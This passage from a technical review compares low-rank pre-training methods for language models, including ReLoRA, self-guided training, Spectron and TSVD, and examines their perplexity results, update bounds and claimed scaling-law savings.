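CoLA stayed within 3% of the dense model at every size. GaLore was about 2% worse than the dense model, and SLTrain was 5% to 6% worse. ReLoRA was 25%, 43% and 54% worse at the three sizes. Each figure comes from one run, but ReLoRA's gap of 9 to 11 points is more than 20 times the run-to-run variation that Loeschcke and colleagues found at these sizes. The order of the other methods is less certain.

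CoLA and SLTrain also start from random weights, so low-rank training does not need a dense warm-up in general. Unlike ReLoRA, they have no frozen random matrix, and all their weights can learn. A ReLoRA model keeps its random matrix in every layer, and its adapters can only add to it. LoQT also keeps such a matrix and came close to matching dense training, but unlike ReLoRA, it aligns each new adapter with the gradient's strongest directions.

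In the GaLore paper, Zhao and colleagues had tested the same shortened form of ReLoRA and tuned the learning rate for each method. They reported perplexities of 37.04, 29.37, 29.08 and 18.33 at 60M, 130M, 350M and 1B. The table shows how much higher ReLoRA's perplexity was than that of the dense model in the same study:

| Study | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ablation | – | 26% | – | – |
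| GaLore paper | 9% | 17% | 55% | 18% |
| 2026 comparison | 25% | 43% | 54% | – |

The gap grew with model size in the 2026 comparison and between the two models of Weiss and colleagues. This seems to contradict the original claim that ReLoRA becomes more efficient as models grow. But embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model, so more of its quality depends on the adapters. The 1B result in the GaLore paper also doesn't follow this trend.

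ReLoRA's 350M result in that paper looks like a problem with the settings. Its perplexity was almost the same as for the 130M model, and plain LoRA, which has no restarts, did better at 25.58. ReLoRA beat plain LoRA at 130M and 1B but did worse at 60M and 350M. Zhao and colleagues say that ReLoRA's merging interval and its learning rate and optimiser resets need careful tuning.

### Whether the methods reach the same basin

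The training loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. Training moves downhill into a basin. Shivagunde and colleagues tested whether two methods end in the same basin by walking in a straight line from one finished model to the other:

θ(β) = (1 − β)θ_A + βθ_B.

At β = 0 the weights are those of model A, at β = 1 they are those of model B, and in between they are a weighted average. The barrier is the highest loss along this path minus the average loss of the two models. A barrier near zero means the models share a basin. For methods that store thin or sparse matrices, the matrices were first multiplied out into dense weights. CoLA was excluded because its nonlinear function makes this impossible.

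Every pair of methods had a barrier of about 2 to 8, and the barriers grew during training. These barriers are very large. The dense 350M model has a loss of about 3, so a barrier of 7 means a loss of about 10 at the worst point, roughly the loss of a model that gives each of about 32,000 tokens the same probability.

Shivagunde and colleagues concluded that each method reaches its own basin, but they had no control comparing two dense runs that differed only in their random start. Such runs can also have large barriers between them. Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, along with their weights, does not change the function the network computes, but averaging the reordered network with the original would mix unrelated units and could ruin the model. A barrier therefore shows that two sets of weights differ, but the models may still behave alike.

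Being closer to the dense model did not mean better quality either. ReLoRA had the worst perplexity, even though it had the second-lowest barrier to the dense model, after Fira, and its activations were the closest to the dense model's when averaged over the layers. CoLA nearly matched the dense model's perplexity, although its activations pointed in unrelated directions.

ReLoRA's loss did rise more sharply around the final weights than that of the other methods. When Shivagunde and colleagues moved each model's weights in 100 random directions, the average increase in loss was 10 to 100 times as large for ReLoRA as for the other methods. The test moves every weight by a similar absolute amount, so a model with smaller weights can look sharper for that reason alone. The researchers leave open how best to correct for this.

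### Perplexity and scores on language tasks

Shivagunde and colleagues also gave the finished models eleven language tasks without any further training. The tasks covered common sense, world knowledge, reading, grammar and logic. Averaging the scores they list for each task gives:

| Average score | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 37.9 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| GaLore | 39.0 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
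| Fira | 39.7 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| CoLA | 39.0 | 41.0 | 43.4 |
| SLTrain | 38.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| ReLoRA, no dense warm-up | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 |

At 60M, ReLoRA scored slightly higher than the dense model despite a far worse perplexity. At 350M, it was almost 3 points behind. Each average has a standard error of about 0.6 from the limited number of test questions alone, so most of the differences among the other methods could be due to chance. Several tasks were also too hard for models of this size, which scored close to guessing.

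The mismatches are clearer on individual tasks. At 350M, Fira had the best perplexity but scored 76.2 on BLiMP, below the dense model's 79.5 and about level with ReLoRA's 76.6. CoLA led on ReCoRD, a reading test, with 55.5, against 47.0 for Fira and 45.4 for the dense model. ReLoRA trailed the dense model on BLiMP at all three sizes, by 4.6, 1.3 and 2.9 points, which agrees with the grammar result of Weiss and colleagues.

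To measure how well perplexity predicts the scores, Shivagunde and colleagues fitted a linear formula to 90 checkpoints and tested it on a model size they had left out of the fit. With validation loss alone, the correlation between predicted and actual average scores was 0.873. Adding eight measures of rank, barriers and activations raised it to 0.913, while those eight without the loss reached only 0.498. The true gain from adding the eight may be smaller, because they were chosen for correlating with the scores in the same direction at all three sizes, including the one left out.

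### How far the results apply to ReLoRA as published

The studies agree that ReLoRA performs poorly when it starts from random weights. Only the 11M model came close to dense training, and embeddings make up 86% of its weights. The poor results matter to anyone who wants to use ReLoRA on a machine too small for dense training, but they are weak evidence against the published method. That method uses a dense warm-up because Lialin and colleagues had already seen poor results without one.

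The experimental settings add to the uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues tried a single configuration and acknowledge that it may not show ReLoRA at its best. Shivagunde and colleagues reused the original team's settings for runs with a dense warm-up. If these included a restart every 5,000 steps, their 60M run of 10,000 steps used only two adapters. Neither study tested models with a billion or more parameters, the sizes at which the original paper found the largest gain from restarts.

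Only the original ablation ran ReLoRA both ways under the same conditions, and only at 130 million parameters.

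## Self-guided training: fading the dense weights out

ReLoRA trains dense weights first and low-rank updates afterwards, whereas self-guided training trains dense and factorised weights together. Early in training, each factorised layer has a dense matrix beside it, and that matrix's share of the output shrinks to zero. *Building on Efficient Foundations* (Wei, Moalla and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the feed-forward layers of language models. It left the attention matrices dense, along with the first feed-forward block, because factorising that block hurt quality too much.

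In the main tests, the rank r was a quarter of the model's width, which keeps just under a third of the weights in a feed-forward block.

### Why the factors train badly

A factorised layer can store the same matrix in infinitely many ways. For any invertible r × r matrix C,

ABᵀ = (AC)(C⁻¹Bᵀ).

All these pairs of factors give the same output, but they train differently. In the smallest case, A and B are single numbers a and b, and a gradient step changes the product ab by about −η(a² + b²)G. If a = b = 1, the change is 2ηG in size. If a = 10 and b = 0.1, the product is still 1, but the change is about 100ηG.

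Wei and colleagues argue that this symmetry does the most damage early in training, when the feature each hidden unit will respond to is being determined. Training has to suppress some weights and strengthen others, and with factors there are also several equivalent ways to make each change, among which it must select. Each factor's gradient is computed with the other factor held fixed, so when both grow to strengthen the same feature, their product overshoots.

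They looked for the effect in a four-layer transformer of width 768, trained on WikiText-103 with factors of rank 128. The factorised model either learned slowly or had sudden spikes in its loss, and tuning the learning rate and the limit on gradient size tended to swap one problem for the other. The spikes came with large gradients.

Wei and colleagues explain this by the size of the factors, which they measured by the spectral norms of AAᵀ and BBᵀ. They drew random factors of many shapes and found norms well above and well below 1. For example, when the entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, a factor with 768 inputs and rank 128 has a norm of about 0.6, and one with 8,192 inputs and rank 512 has a norm of about 5. Layers with very low rank tended to have small norms and learn slowly, while larger ones had large norms and more loss spikes.

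This evidence is only a correlation, because no experiment changed the norms while keeping everything else fixed. The norms also come from freshly drawn matrices, whereas the low-rank models in the main experiments used spectral initialisation.

### The mixture

During the guidance phase, each layer computes

output = α·Wx + (1 − α)·A(Bᵀx),

where W is the dense matrix and α falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve. Wei and colleagues ran this phase over the first half of training. In the usual cosine formula, α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) at step t of a phase of T steps.

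W starts equal to ABᵀ, so the mixture initially gives the same output as the factors alone for any α. A developer can therefore start guidance at any point, including in fine-tuning, without abruptly changing the model's output. Nothing limits the rank of the updates to W, so its rank can grow from the first update.

A 2 × 2 layer shows what the fade does. Suppose that training has given W the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that the factors have rank one and hold the closest matrix they can, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). For the input (1, 1), W outputs (2, 1) and the factors output (2, 0). In a run of 20,000 steps with guidance over the first 10,000, and with both matrices held fixed for simplicity, the mixture is:

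| Step | α | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.85 | 0.85 × (2, 1) + 0.15 × (2, 0) | (2, 0.85) |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 × (2, 1) + 0.50 × (2, 0) | (2, 0.50) |
| 7,500 | 0.15 | 0.15 × (2, 1) + 0.85 × (2, 0) | (2, 0.15) |

The layer has full rank until the last step of the phase. The part of the layer that the factors cannot represent fades gradually, so the rest of the network has thousands of steps to adjust.

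In a real run the matrices keep training. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed matrix, W receives αG, A receives (1 − α)GB and B receives (1 − α)GᵀA. No term in the loss pulls ABᵀ towards W, so the factors learn from W only indirectly. The rest of the network adapts to the features W has learned, and as W's share falls, the gradient pushes the factors to make up for its lost contribution.

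The schedule also protects the factors when the learning rate is highest, because α is still about 0.9 when the learning-rate warm-up ends, a tenth of the way through the run. But guidance does not limit the size of the factors. Once α reaches zero, the layer trains exactly like a plain factorised layer, so the method can help only by giving the factors a better starting point for the rest of training.

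### A cheaper random version

Computing both branches at every step takes more computation than dense training. Wei and colleagues therefore drew a random number between 0 and 1 at each forward pass and used the mixture only if the number was below α. Otherwise the layer used the factors alone. Because α averages one half over the cosine curve, this halves the extra arithmetic.

It also makes the fade faster. The dense branch runs in a fraction α of the steps and has weight α when it runs, so its average weight in the output is α². That is 25% halfway through the phase and about 2% three quarters of the way through. Perplexity was only slightly worse with the random version than with the full one, at 28.02 versus 27.90 with 110 million parameters and 19.90 versus 19.81 with 335 million.

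### Results

Wei and colleagues trained models of four sizes on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web text. They used 20 tokens per parameter to train each dense model, from 2.2 billion tokens for the smallest to 25.5 billion for the largest. The factorised models used the same learning rates and batch sizes as the dense ones.

| | 110M | 335M | 729M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters after factorising, millions | 74 | 202 | 431 | 744 |
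| Operations saved by plain factorisation | 28% | 35% | 37% | 39% |
| Perplexity, dense | 25.97 | 18.29 | 14.29 | 12.46 |
| Plain factorisation, same text | 29.22 | 20.60 | 15.69 | 13.55 |
| Self-guided, same text | 28.02 | 19.90 | – | – |
| Plain factorisation, more new text, dense model's operations | 26.92 | 18.84 | 14.76 | 12.76 |
| Self-guided, some text repeated, dense model's operations | 26.75 | 18.75 | 14.66 | 12.86 |

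On the same text, guidance closed 36% of the gap in loss between plain factorisation and dense training at 110 million parameters, and 29% at 335 million. The plain factorised models may be somewhat weak baselines, because factorised layers are sensitive to the learning rate and nobody tuned it for them.

The last two rows are equal-compute comparisons. Wei and colleagues used the operations saved in the guided models to repeat the text from the guidance phase at the end of training, so that the factors could learn it without the dense matrix. This brought the 1.3B model to within 0.4 of the dense one, the paper's headline result. At the two sizes with both figures, more than half of the improvement over plain factorisation came from the extra steps.

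A plain factorised model given the same budget and more new text did almost as well. The guided model was better by 0.17, 0.09 and 0.10 at the three smaller sizes and worse by 0.10 at 1.3 billion. Each figure comes from one run, so differences this small may be chance. The clearer benefit of guidance is that it needs less text. At the largest size, the plain model trained on 41.5 billion different tokens and the guided one on 25.5 billion.

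The pattern was similar for two other ways of shrinking a layer. BlockShuffle uses two matrices that are zero outside blocks along the diagonal, with a shuffle between them to mix information across blocks. BlockDense uses one such matrix followed by an ordinary thin one. On the same text at 335 million parameters, guidance lowered perplexity from 21.12 to 20.36 for BlockShuffle and from 20.85 to 20.10 for BlockDense. At 1.3 billion parameters and equal compute, both did slightly better when trained on more new text than when trained with guidance.

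Wei and colleagues also narrowed the attention layers, to keep them in proportion to the smaller feed-forward layers, and used a rank of half the width. The comparison here is with dense models that use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values to save memory:

| Same number of training operations | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, medium | 335M | 18.23 |
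| Narrower and factorised, self-guided | 219M | 18.04 |
| Narrower and factorised, more new text | 219M | 17.89 |
| Dense, large | 729M | 14.40 |
| Narrower and factorised, self-guided | 464M | 14.40 |
| Narrower and factorised, more new text | 464M | 14.27 |

The guided models matched or beat the dense ones with about 35% fewer parameters when both trained on the same amount of distinct text. When more new text was available, training on it was again the better use of the operations.

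Wei and colleagues trained a 985-million-parameter model without guidance, using a rank of half the width, and it reached a perplexity of 12.86 with about 20% fewer operations and 14% less time. *More-Efficient Training for Transformers*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, wrongly attributes these results to self-guided training. The guided 1.3B model in the first table reached the same perplexity with a rank of a quarter of the width, but it used as many operations as dense training.

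### Fading compared with an abrupt switch

Wei and colleagues tested two other ways of getting from dense weights to factors in the 110M model:

| Method, 110M model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense throughout | 25.97 |
| Self-guided over the first half | 28.02 |
| Dense for half the run, then split into factors | 28.56 |
| Factorised from the start | 29.22 |
| Rank lowered in steps | 29.35 |

The abrupt switch closed only a fifth of the gap in loss between plain factorisation and dense training, while self-guided training closed just over a third. Wei and colleagues report that splitting the matrices can make the loss jump. In the 2 × 2 example, the second output would drop from 1 to 0 in a single step. The abrupt switch also uses about 5% more operations than the random version of guidance, because it trains dense feed-forward layers at every step in the first half of the run.

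This is weaker evidence against dense warm-ups in general, because it covers one model size and one switching point, halfway through the run. Pufferfish and Kamalakara et al. switched earlier, and nobody has compared fading with an earlier switch. Lowering the rank in steps did no better than factorising from the start, so a gradual change is not enough by itself.

### The cost of guidance

Wei and colleagues put the extra arithmetic at 25% of the original dense feed-forward layers' operations, averaged over the whole run, because the dense branch runs in half the steps of a phase that lasts half the run. Self-guided training raised the whole model's total operations by 14% at 110 million parameters (from 1.22 to 1.39 × 10¹⁸) and by 20% at 335 million (from 1.01 to 1.21 × 10¹⁹). Both of the higher totals were still about a fifth below dense training.

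Janson and colleagues also give the overhead as about 25%, but in one place they describe it as the extra cost during guidance and in another as an increase over the factorised model's total. The difference matters because they factorised the attention layers too. In their 454M model the dense matrices hold nearly twice as many weights as the factors, so a quarter of the dense operations would add roughly 40% to the factorised model's total.

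Memory is the larger obstacle. During guidance, the machine holds both the dense matrices and the factors, along with gradients and Adam's averages for each. For the 1.3B model, the 744 million weights and the 772 million in the extra dense matrices total 1,516 million, 19% more than in dense training. The random version needs just as much memory because the dense weights must be available for any step that uses them. PreLoRA's joint phase has a similar peak, but PreLoRA keeps its dense matrices afterwards, while self-guided training discards them and finishes with a model of 744 million parameters.

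At inference, the factorised feed-forward layers also ran about 2.5 times as fast as dense ones on large batches, at widths of 1,536 and above. But when a model produces text for one user at a time, the processor is mostly idle, and two small multiplications can take longer than one large one. Wei and colleagues suggest keeping a merged dense copy for that case, which gives up the memory saving.

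### A retest with every layer factorised

Janson and colleagues later used self-guided training as a baseline in models whose attention and feed-forward layers were factorised at a rank of a quarter of the width. Compared with plain AdamW, it lowered perplexity from 26.43 to 24.17 at 94 million parameters and from 14.57 to 13.70 at 454 million, but made almost no difference at 297 million (15.53 against 15.54).

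The benefit also depended on rank. In the 94M model, guidance lowered the loss from 3.274 with plain AdamW to 3.240 when the rank was a quarter of the width, but raised it by 0.011 and 0.016 when the rank was 0.4 and 0.5 of the width. Guidance may therefore help mainly when the rank is low. Spectron, which uses no dense matrices, did better than both guidance and plain AdamW at every size and rank tested.

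## Spectron and TSVD: factors that stay stable from the first step

Two methods from 2026 keep the factors stable without the temporary dense matrix that self-guided training uses. Spectron, which Janson and colleagues presented at ICML, limits how much each training step can change a factorised layer. TSVD stores the layer in a form that prevents the factors from growing. Both start from random weights and keep only the embeddings dense.

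### How a factorised update grows

Suppose that one training step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB. The layer's matrix W = ABᵀ then changes by

ΔW = ΔA·Bᵀ + A·ΔBᵀ + ΔA·ΔBᵀ.

The first two terms multiply a step in one factor by the whole of the other factor, so large factors make large updates. If A and B both have a spectral norm of 1 and each step has a norm of 0.01, the update to W has a norm of at most 0.0201. If A is ten times larger and B ten times smaller, W is the same, and Adam's steps stay about the same size because Adam divides out the scale of the gradient. The update to W can then have a norm of up to 0.1011, about five times as large.

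The loss depends only on W, so it does not counteract such a drift. Weight decay pushes the factors toward an even split, but slowly.

Janson and colleagues trained a dense and a factorised model with AdamW and compared the updates to the matrix that produces the attention output of the fourth layer. The spectral norm of the factorised update was 10 to 30 times as high. This norm limits how much an update can change the layer's output. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the typical change in an output is at most √(n/m)·‖ΔW‖ for a matrix with n inputs and m outputs. In a square layer, an update with 30 times the spectral norm can therefore change the output 30 times as much in one step, which also changes the input to every later layer.

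### The Spectron step

Wei and colleagues had already linked loss spikes to large factors, but they responded by adding a dense matrix. Spectron instead changes the optimiser. Each step works as follows:

1. It keeps a running average of the gradient for each factor, as Muon does.
2. It orthogonalises each average, again as in Muon, by setting every singular value to 1. Five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplications, do this approximately.
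3. It estimates the spectral norms ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the strongest direction. Spectron saves the vector between steps, so one round per step is enough.
4. It subtracts both results from the factors, after multiplying them by the step size ρ = η / (‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1), where η is the learning rate.

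The step size follows from two rules about spectral norms. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Since ΔA and ΔB both have norm ρ,

‖ΔW‖ ≤ ρ‖B‖ + ρ‖A‖ + ρ².

For ρ below 1, ρ² is smaller than ρ, so the right-hand side is at most ρ(‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1), which equals η. Each update therefore moves W by at most the learning rate, however large the factors are.

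Take η = 0.01, ‖A‖ = 2 and ‖B‖ = 3. The step size is 0.01 / 6, or about 0.0017. The table gives the largest possible norm of each term, and compares it with orthogonalised steps of a fixed size and with Spectron's steps after a rescaling of the factors:

| Method | ΔA·Bᵀ | A·ΔBᵀ | ΔA·ΔBᵀ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised steps of size 0.01 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |
| Spectron | 0.0050 | 0.0033 | 0.000003 | 0.0083 |
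| Spectron, with A ten times larger and B ten times smaller | 0.0001 | 0.0094 | below 0.000001 | 0.0095 |

The guarantee is slightly weaker in practice than in theory. With the published coefficients, Newton–Schulz iteration can leave singular values as high as about 1.2, and power iteration can underestimate a norm but never overestimate it. Both errors make the step too large. In the example, a step 20% too large would bring the total to 0.0100, right at the limit. The bound also applies to each update separately, so it does not stop W from growing over many steps.

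The last row of the table shows a weakness that *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) proved in general. Spectron's update depends on how the two factors share the scale of W. After the rescaling, the total stays below the limit, but almost all of it comes from the change in B. The layer can still learn which inputs to respond to, but its output directions, which A determines, barely move.

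Cesista and colleagues' own optimiser removes this dependence on the scale of the factors. It multiplies the gradient for A by the inverse square root of the small r × r matrix BᵀB, which removes the effect of B's size, then orthogonalises the result and multiplies by the inverse square root again. The gradient for B is treated the same way using A, so ΔA·Bᵀ and A·ΔBᵀ each have a norm of exactly η/2. Cesista and colleagues tested the method only on character-level models trained on TinyShakespeare, a small text dataset. They expect Spectron's weakness to matter most in fine-tuning from badly unbalanced factors. Spectron's own pre-training runs use spectral initialisation, which starts both factors at the same norm.

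### What each part contributes

Janson and colleagues switched the two parts of the method on and off in a factorised model with 94 million parameters:

| Orthogonalised updates | Step size adjusted to the norms | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,042.02 | 6.95 |
| No | Yes | 24.01 | 3.18 |
| Yes | No | 20.95 | 3.04 |
| Yes | Yes | 20.26 | 3.00 |

This is better evidence for the spectral-norm explanation than a correlation would be, because changing only the step size fixed a run that had barely learned anything. But the first row uses plain gradient descent with momentum instead of AdamW, and few people would train a transformer that way.

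Orthogonalisation alone, which amounts to running Muon on each factor, reached 20.95. The adjusted step size, which is the new part of Spectron, therefore lowered the loss by only about 0.03. The published tables do not include the variation between runs, so it is uncertain whether the adjusted step size helped or hurt. Most of Spectron's advantage over methods that use AdamW probably comes from Muon.

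Spectron also remained stable at a learning rate of 0.01, at which AdamW diverged, but the same learning rate gives the two optimizers steps of very different sizes. AdamW moves each entry of a factor by about the learning rate. In a 768 × 192 factor, moving every entry by 0.01 produces a step with a spectral norm between 0.3 and 3.8, depending on how closely the signs align. Spectron's step in the same factor has a spectral norm below 0.01.

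### Results against other low-rank methods

Janson and colleagues trained models of the LLaMA design on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. They tried several learning rates and weight decays for every method and reported the best result:

| Perplexity | 94M | 297M | 454M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 26.43 | 15.54 | 14.57 |
| Self-guided training | 24.17 | 15.53 | 13.70 |
| Spectron | 21.86 | 14.62 | 12.11 |

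Spectron's perplexity was 6% to 12% lower than that of self-guided training and 6% to 17% lower than AdamW's. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, the largest model scored 40.1% with Spectron, 34.9% with self-guided training and 34.1% with AdamW. Guessing gives 25%. Differences on two other tests were 2 points or less.

Both baselines used AdamW. Janson and colleagues also tried self-guided training with Muon, which allowed higher learning rates but gave a worse final model. When they factorised only the feed-forward layers, as Wei and colleagues had done, Spectron still performed better.

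At the smallest size, they extended the comparison to other methods in the literature:

| Method, 94M trainable parameters | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with Spectron |
|---|---|---|
| Plain factors | 26.43 (AdamW) | 21.86 |
| LORO | 24.56 | – |
| CoLA | 24.21 | 19.95 |
| ReLoRA, with a dense warm-up | 26.06 | 22.70 |
| SST | 29.40 | 23.40 |

SST (sparse spectral training) stores each matrix as its singular values and directions and updates only some of them at a time. Spectron improved every method it was combined with, and its plain factors beat ReLoRA even though ReLoRA had a dense warm-up and kept 162 million parameters in memory. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) similarly found that Muon-style updates generally worked better than AdamW for ReLoRA at rank 32. In these experiments, the choice of optimiser made at least as much difference as the choice between factors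 and adapters.

The combination with CoLA needs a separate argument because CoLA puts a nonlinear function between the factors. If that function only sets negative numbers to zero, it never increases a number's magnitude or the distance between two numbers. The change in the layer's output therefore has the same limit as before.

### How much rank the models keep

The models are less compressed than the stated rank suggests. Janson and colleagues set the rank of each matrix to a quarter of its number of inputs. In a feed-forward block, two of the three matrices expand the layer's width and the third reduces it back. The third has many more inputs than outputs, so a quarter of its inputs is a large share of its full rank.

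The 780M model is 1,536 wide, and its published parameter counts add up only if this matrix has rank 1,024, two thirds of the maximum. Its factors then have 92% as many weights as the dense version. The other matrices have rank 384.

The same rule affects a test in which Spectron beat dense training. At ranks of 0.4 and 0.5 times the number of inputs, the factorised version of the 134M model reached losses of 3.028 and 3.013, against 3.070 for the dense model. If Janson and colleagues applied the rule without a cap, these two factorised models had about 120 and 138 million parameters, so the second was larger than the dense model. At the usual rank of a quarter of the number of inputs, the factorised model had 94 million parameters and a loss of 3.084, slightly worse than the dense model's.

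Lower rank did much more harm. When the rank was an eighth of the number of inputs, perplexity rose from 20.26 to 42.65. With LORO, halving the rank of a 60M model to an eighth of its width raised the loss a fifth as much as it rose here, so the Spectron run may have trained badly as well as lacked capacity. Either way, bounding the update does not make very low ranks usable.

### Matching a dense model with equal compute

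The headline comparison sets the 454M factorised model against a dense model of 780 million parameters trained with Muon. Both used the same number of arithmetic operations and reached the same loss. The factorised model needs fewer operations per token, so it trained for more steps and saw more text:

| | Dense 134M | Factorised 94M | Dense 500M | Factorised 297M | Dense 780M | Factorised 454M |
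|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,786 | 2,556 | 5,664 | 9,537 | 8,657 | 14,878 |
| Tokens, billions | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| Training time, seconds | 1,474 | 2,013 | 15,234 | 17,701 | 30,974 | 36,861 |
| Seconds per step | 0.83 | 0.79 | 2.69 | 1.86 | 3.58 | 2.48 |

The match matters for low-rank training because the smaller model had no dense warm-up and no dense matrices alongside its factors. But matching took 72% more training text, which a developer with limited text would not have.

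The factorised model also took longer to train, by 19% at the largest size and 37% at the smallest. Each step of the 454M model took 69% as long as a step of the dense model, though it needed only 58% of the operations. Spectron added at most 2.4% to the time of AdamW on the same factors, so it is not the cause. Janson and colleagues blame their implementation, in which a factorised layer starts two multiplications on the processor where a dense layer starts one, and the extra starting time outweighs the saving. They also had not optimised the loading of the additional text. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a study of model compression, likewise found that the time for low-rank multiplications does not fall in proportion to rank, partly because small multiplications use the processor less efficiently.

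The 42% size saving is relative to a dense model that probably did not use the same compute well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, estimated how to divide a training budget between parameters and text. Its table implies about 20 tokens per parameter. The Spectron paper describes its dense baselines as following this rule, but the listed steps give the 780M model fewer than 12 tokens per parameter. Both models used about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Under the rule, a dense model with that budget would have roughly 600 million parameters and be trained on 12 billion tokens. The factorised model would be about 24% smaller than that.

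*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data and put the best ratio at 36 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the best dense model for this budget has about 440 million parameters, slightly fewer than the factorised one, so the saving disappears. The loss changes slowly near the best size, so the smaller dense model might not have done much better than the 780M one. But the factorised model would then have to beat it, not just match it.

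Janson and colleagues also report that factorised models have lower perplexity than dense models with the same number of parameters. That comparison favours the factorised models because they trained for much longer. The factorised 454M model used 2.4 times as many operations and 2.6 times as much text as the dense 500M model. Training a dense model of about 454 million parameters on the same 15.6 billion tokens would have tested the claim directly. Mo and colleagues ran such a control for LORO, and the factorised model did better, but the result comes from models with only 94 and 185 million parameters.

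### The scaling law and the 50% saving

Janson and colleagues then asked which model size is best for each training budget. They trained 39 factorised models, with 47 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at four budgets between 2.2 × 10¹⁸ and 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they gave smaller models more text so that every run used the same compute. Small models lacked capacity and large ones lacked text, so the loss formed a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law through the four points:

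best number of parameters ∝ C^0.479, best number of tokens ∝ C^0.521,

where C is the budget. The corresponding exponents for dense models in the Chinchilla study are 0.49 and 0.51. The best factorised model therefore grows slightly more slowly with the budget, and Janson and colleagues estimated the resulting saving in inference as

1 − 1 / C^0.011.

At 10²⁶ operations, this gives 48%, the source of their claim of up to 50%.

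The formula compares only the exponents of the power laws and assumes that the constant in front is the same for both kinds of model. The two best sizes are then equal at C = 1, which means a training run of a single operation. The estimated saving therefore depends on the unit of compute, and counting in trillions of operations changes it to 30%.

The table recalculates the saving at 10²⁶ operations under other assumptions:

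| Assumption | Best factorised model, compared with the best dense one |
|---|---|
| Exponents 0.479 and 0.49, sizes equal at one operation | 48% smaller |
| Same exponents, sizes equal at 10¹² operations | 30% smaller |
| Same exponents, sizes equal at 10¹⁹ operations | 16% smaller |
| Dense exponent 0.462, sizes equal at one operation | 2.8 times as large |
| Dense exponent 0.534, sizes equal at one operation | 96% smaller |

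The third row places the crossing inside the range of budgets that the experiments covered. This choice is just as arbitrary, but models exist at those budgets. The last two rows use the 10th and 90th percentiles that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives for its dense exponent of 0.49. The factorised exponent of 0.479 lies comfortably between them, so the two kinds of model may well have the same exponent.

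Estimates for dense transformers trained on web text vary by far more than 0.011. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published values from 0.45 to 0.58, apart from an early estimate of 0.73, and gets about 0.56 from refitting the Chinchilla data directly. It also shows that the parabola method, which both studies used, introduces errors. The valley is not exactly a parabola, so the lowest point of the fit misses the true one, and the constant in the power law is wrong even on data without noise. If the range of tested sizes is off-centre by an amount that changes with the budget, the exponent is wrong too.

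As a check, Janson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to all 39 runs at once:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They obtained exponents of 0.45 and 0.55 for the best sizes, against 0.46 and 0.54 for the same method in the Chinchilla study, and took the agreement as support. But the fitted values of A and B are both exactly 1,000. That is unlikely to happen by chance, and probably means that the fitting program stopped at an upper limit on those values. The exponents would then partly reflect the limit.

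*Neural Scaling Universality* fits the Chinchilla data well with a fixed exponent of one half for the best model size, so designs can differ only in their constants. If factorised models follow the same exponent, the saving is the same at every budget and depends only on the constant that Janson and colleagues assumed to be equal. Their runs could be used to estimate that constant if someone trained dense models on the same text at the same four budgets. A saving at 10²⁶ operations would still be an extrapolation to nearly three million times the largest budget tested.

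### TSVD: fixing the size of the factors

TSVD, short for truncated singular value decomposition, removes the drift between the factors by changing how the layer is stored. Kamali, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs through Truncated SVD Layers*, write each matrix as

W = (1/√r) · UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, and Σ contains r positive strengths. U and V determine only directions, so W's spectral norm is the largest strength divided by √r.

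Ordinary training steps would soon leave the columns no longer perpendicular. Training therefore updates two unconstrained matrices and uses QR decomposition, a standard method that makes each column perpendicular to the ones before it, to turn each into a matrix with perpendicular columns. The forward pass uses the resulting matrices, and the gradient passes back through the decomposition. Khodak and colleagues' spectral initialisation also starts with perpendicular columns but does not keep them perpendicular during training, and LORO restores an even split between the factors only every few hundred steps.

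TSVD's unconstrained matrices still have an arbitrary scale. Multiplying the one that produces U by 10 leaves U unchanged, but Adam's next step then turns U only about a tenth as far. A drift in scale can therefore slow learning, but it cannot make the layer's output jump. TSVD also lacks Spectron's bound on the update, because the strengths in Σ have no upper limit.

For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix at rank 256, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens, the QR decompositions take only about 0.2% of the operations in the forward pass. Even so, Kamali and colleagues expected a TSVD model to run slower than a dense one if it repeated the decomposition for every small batch. They avoid this by saving U and V and reusing them while gradients accumulate over several small batches before each step. In tests with 60M and 130M models, TSVD became faster than dense training as the number of small batches per step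 increased, up to 32. A developer who does not split batches would not get this benefit.

### Choosing the rank by spectral energy

Kamali and colleagues choose the rank before training and keep it fixed, although they call the selection adaptive. They take a fully trained dense model and find, for each matrix, the smallest rank that keeps a chosen share of the sum of its squared singular values. In a 60M model, the attention value and output matrices needed about 1.5 times the rank of the query and key matrices, and the feed-forward matrices needed about twice the rank of the query and key matrices.

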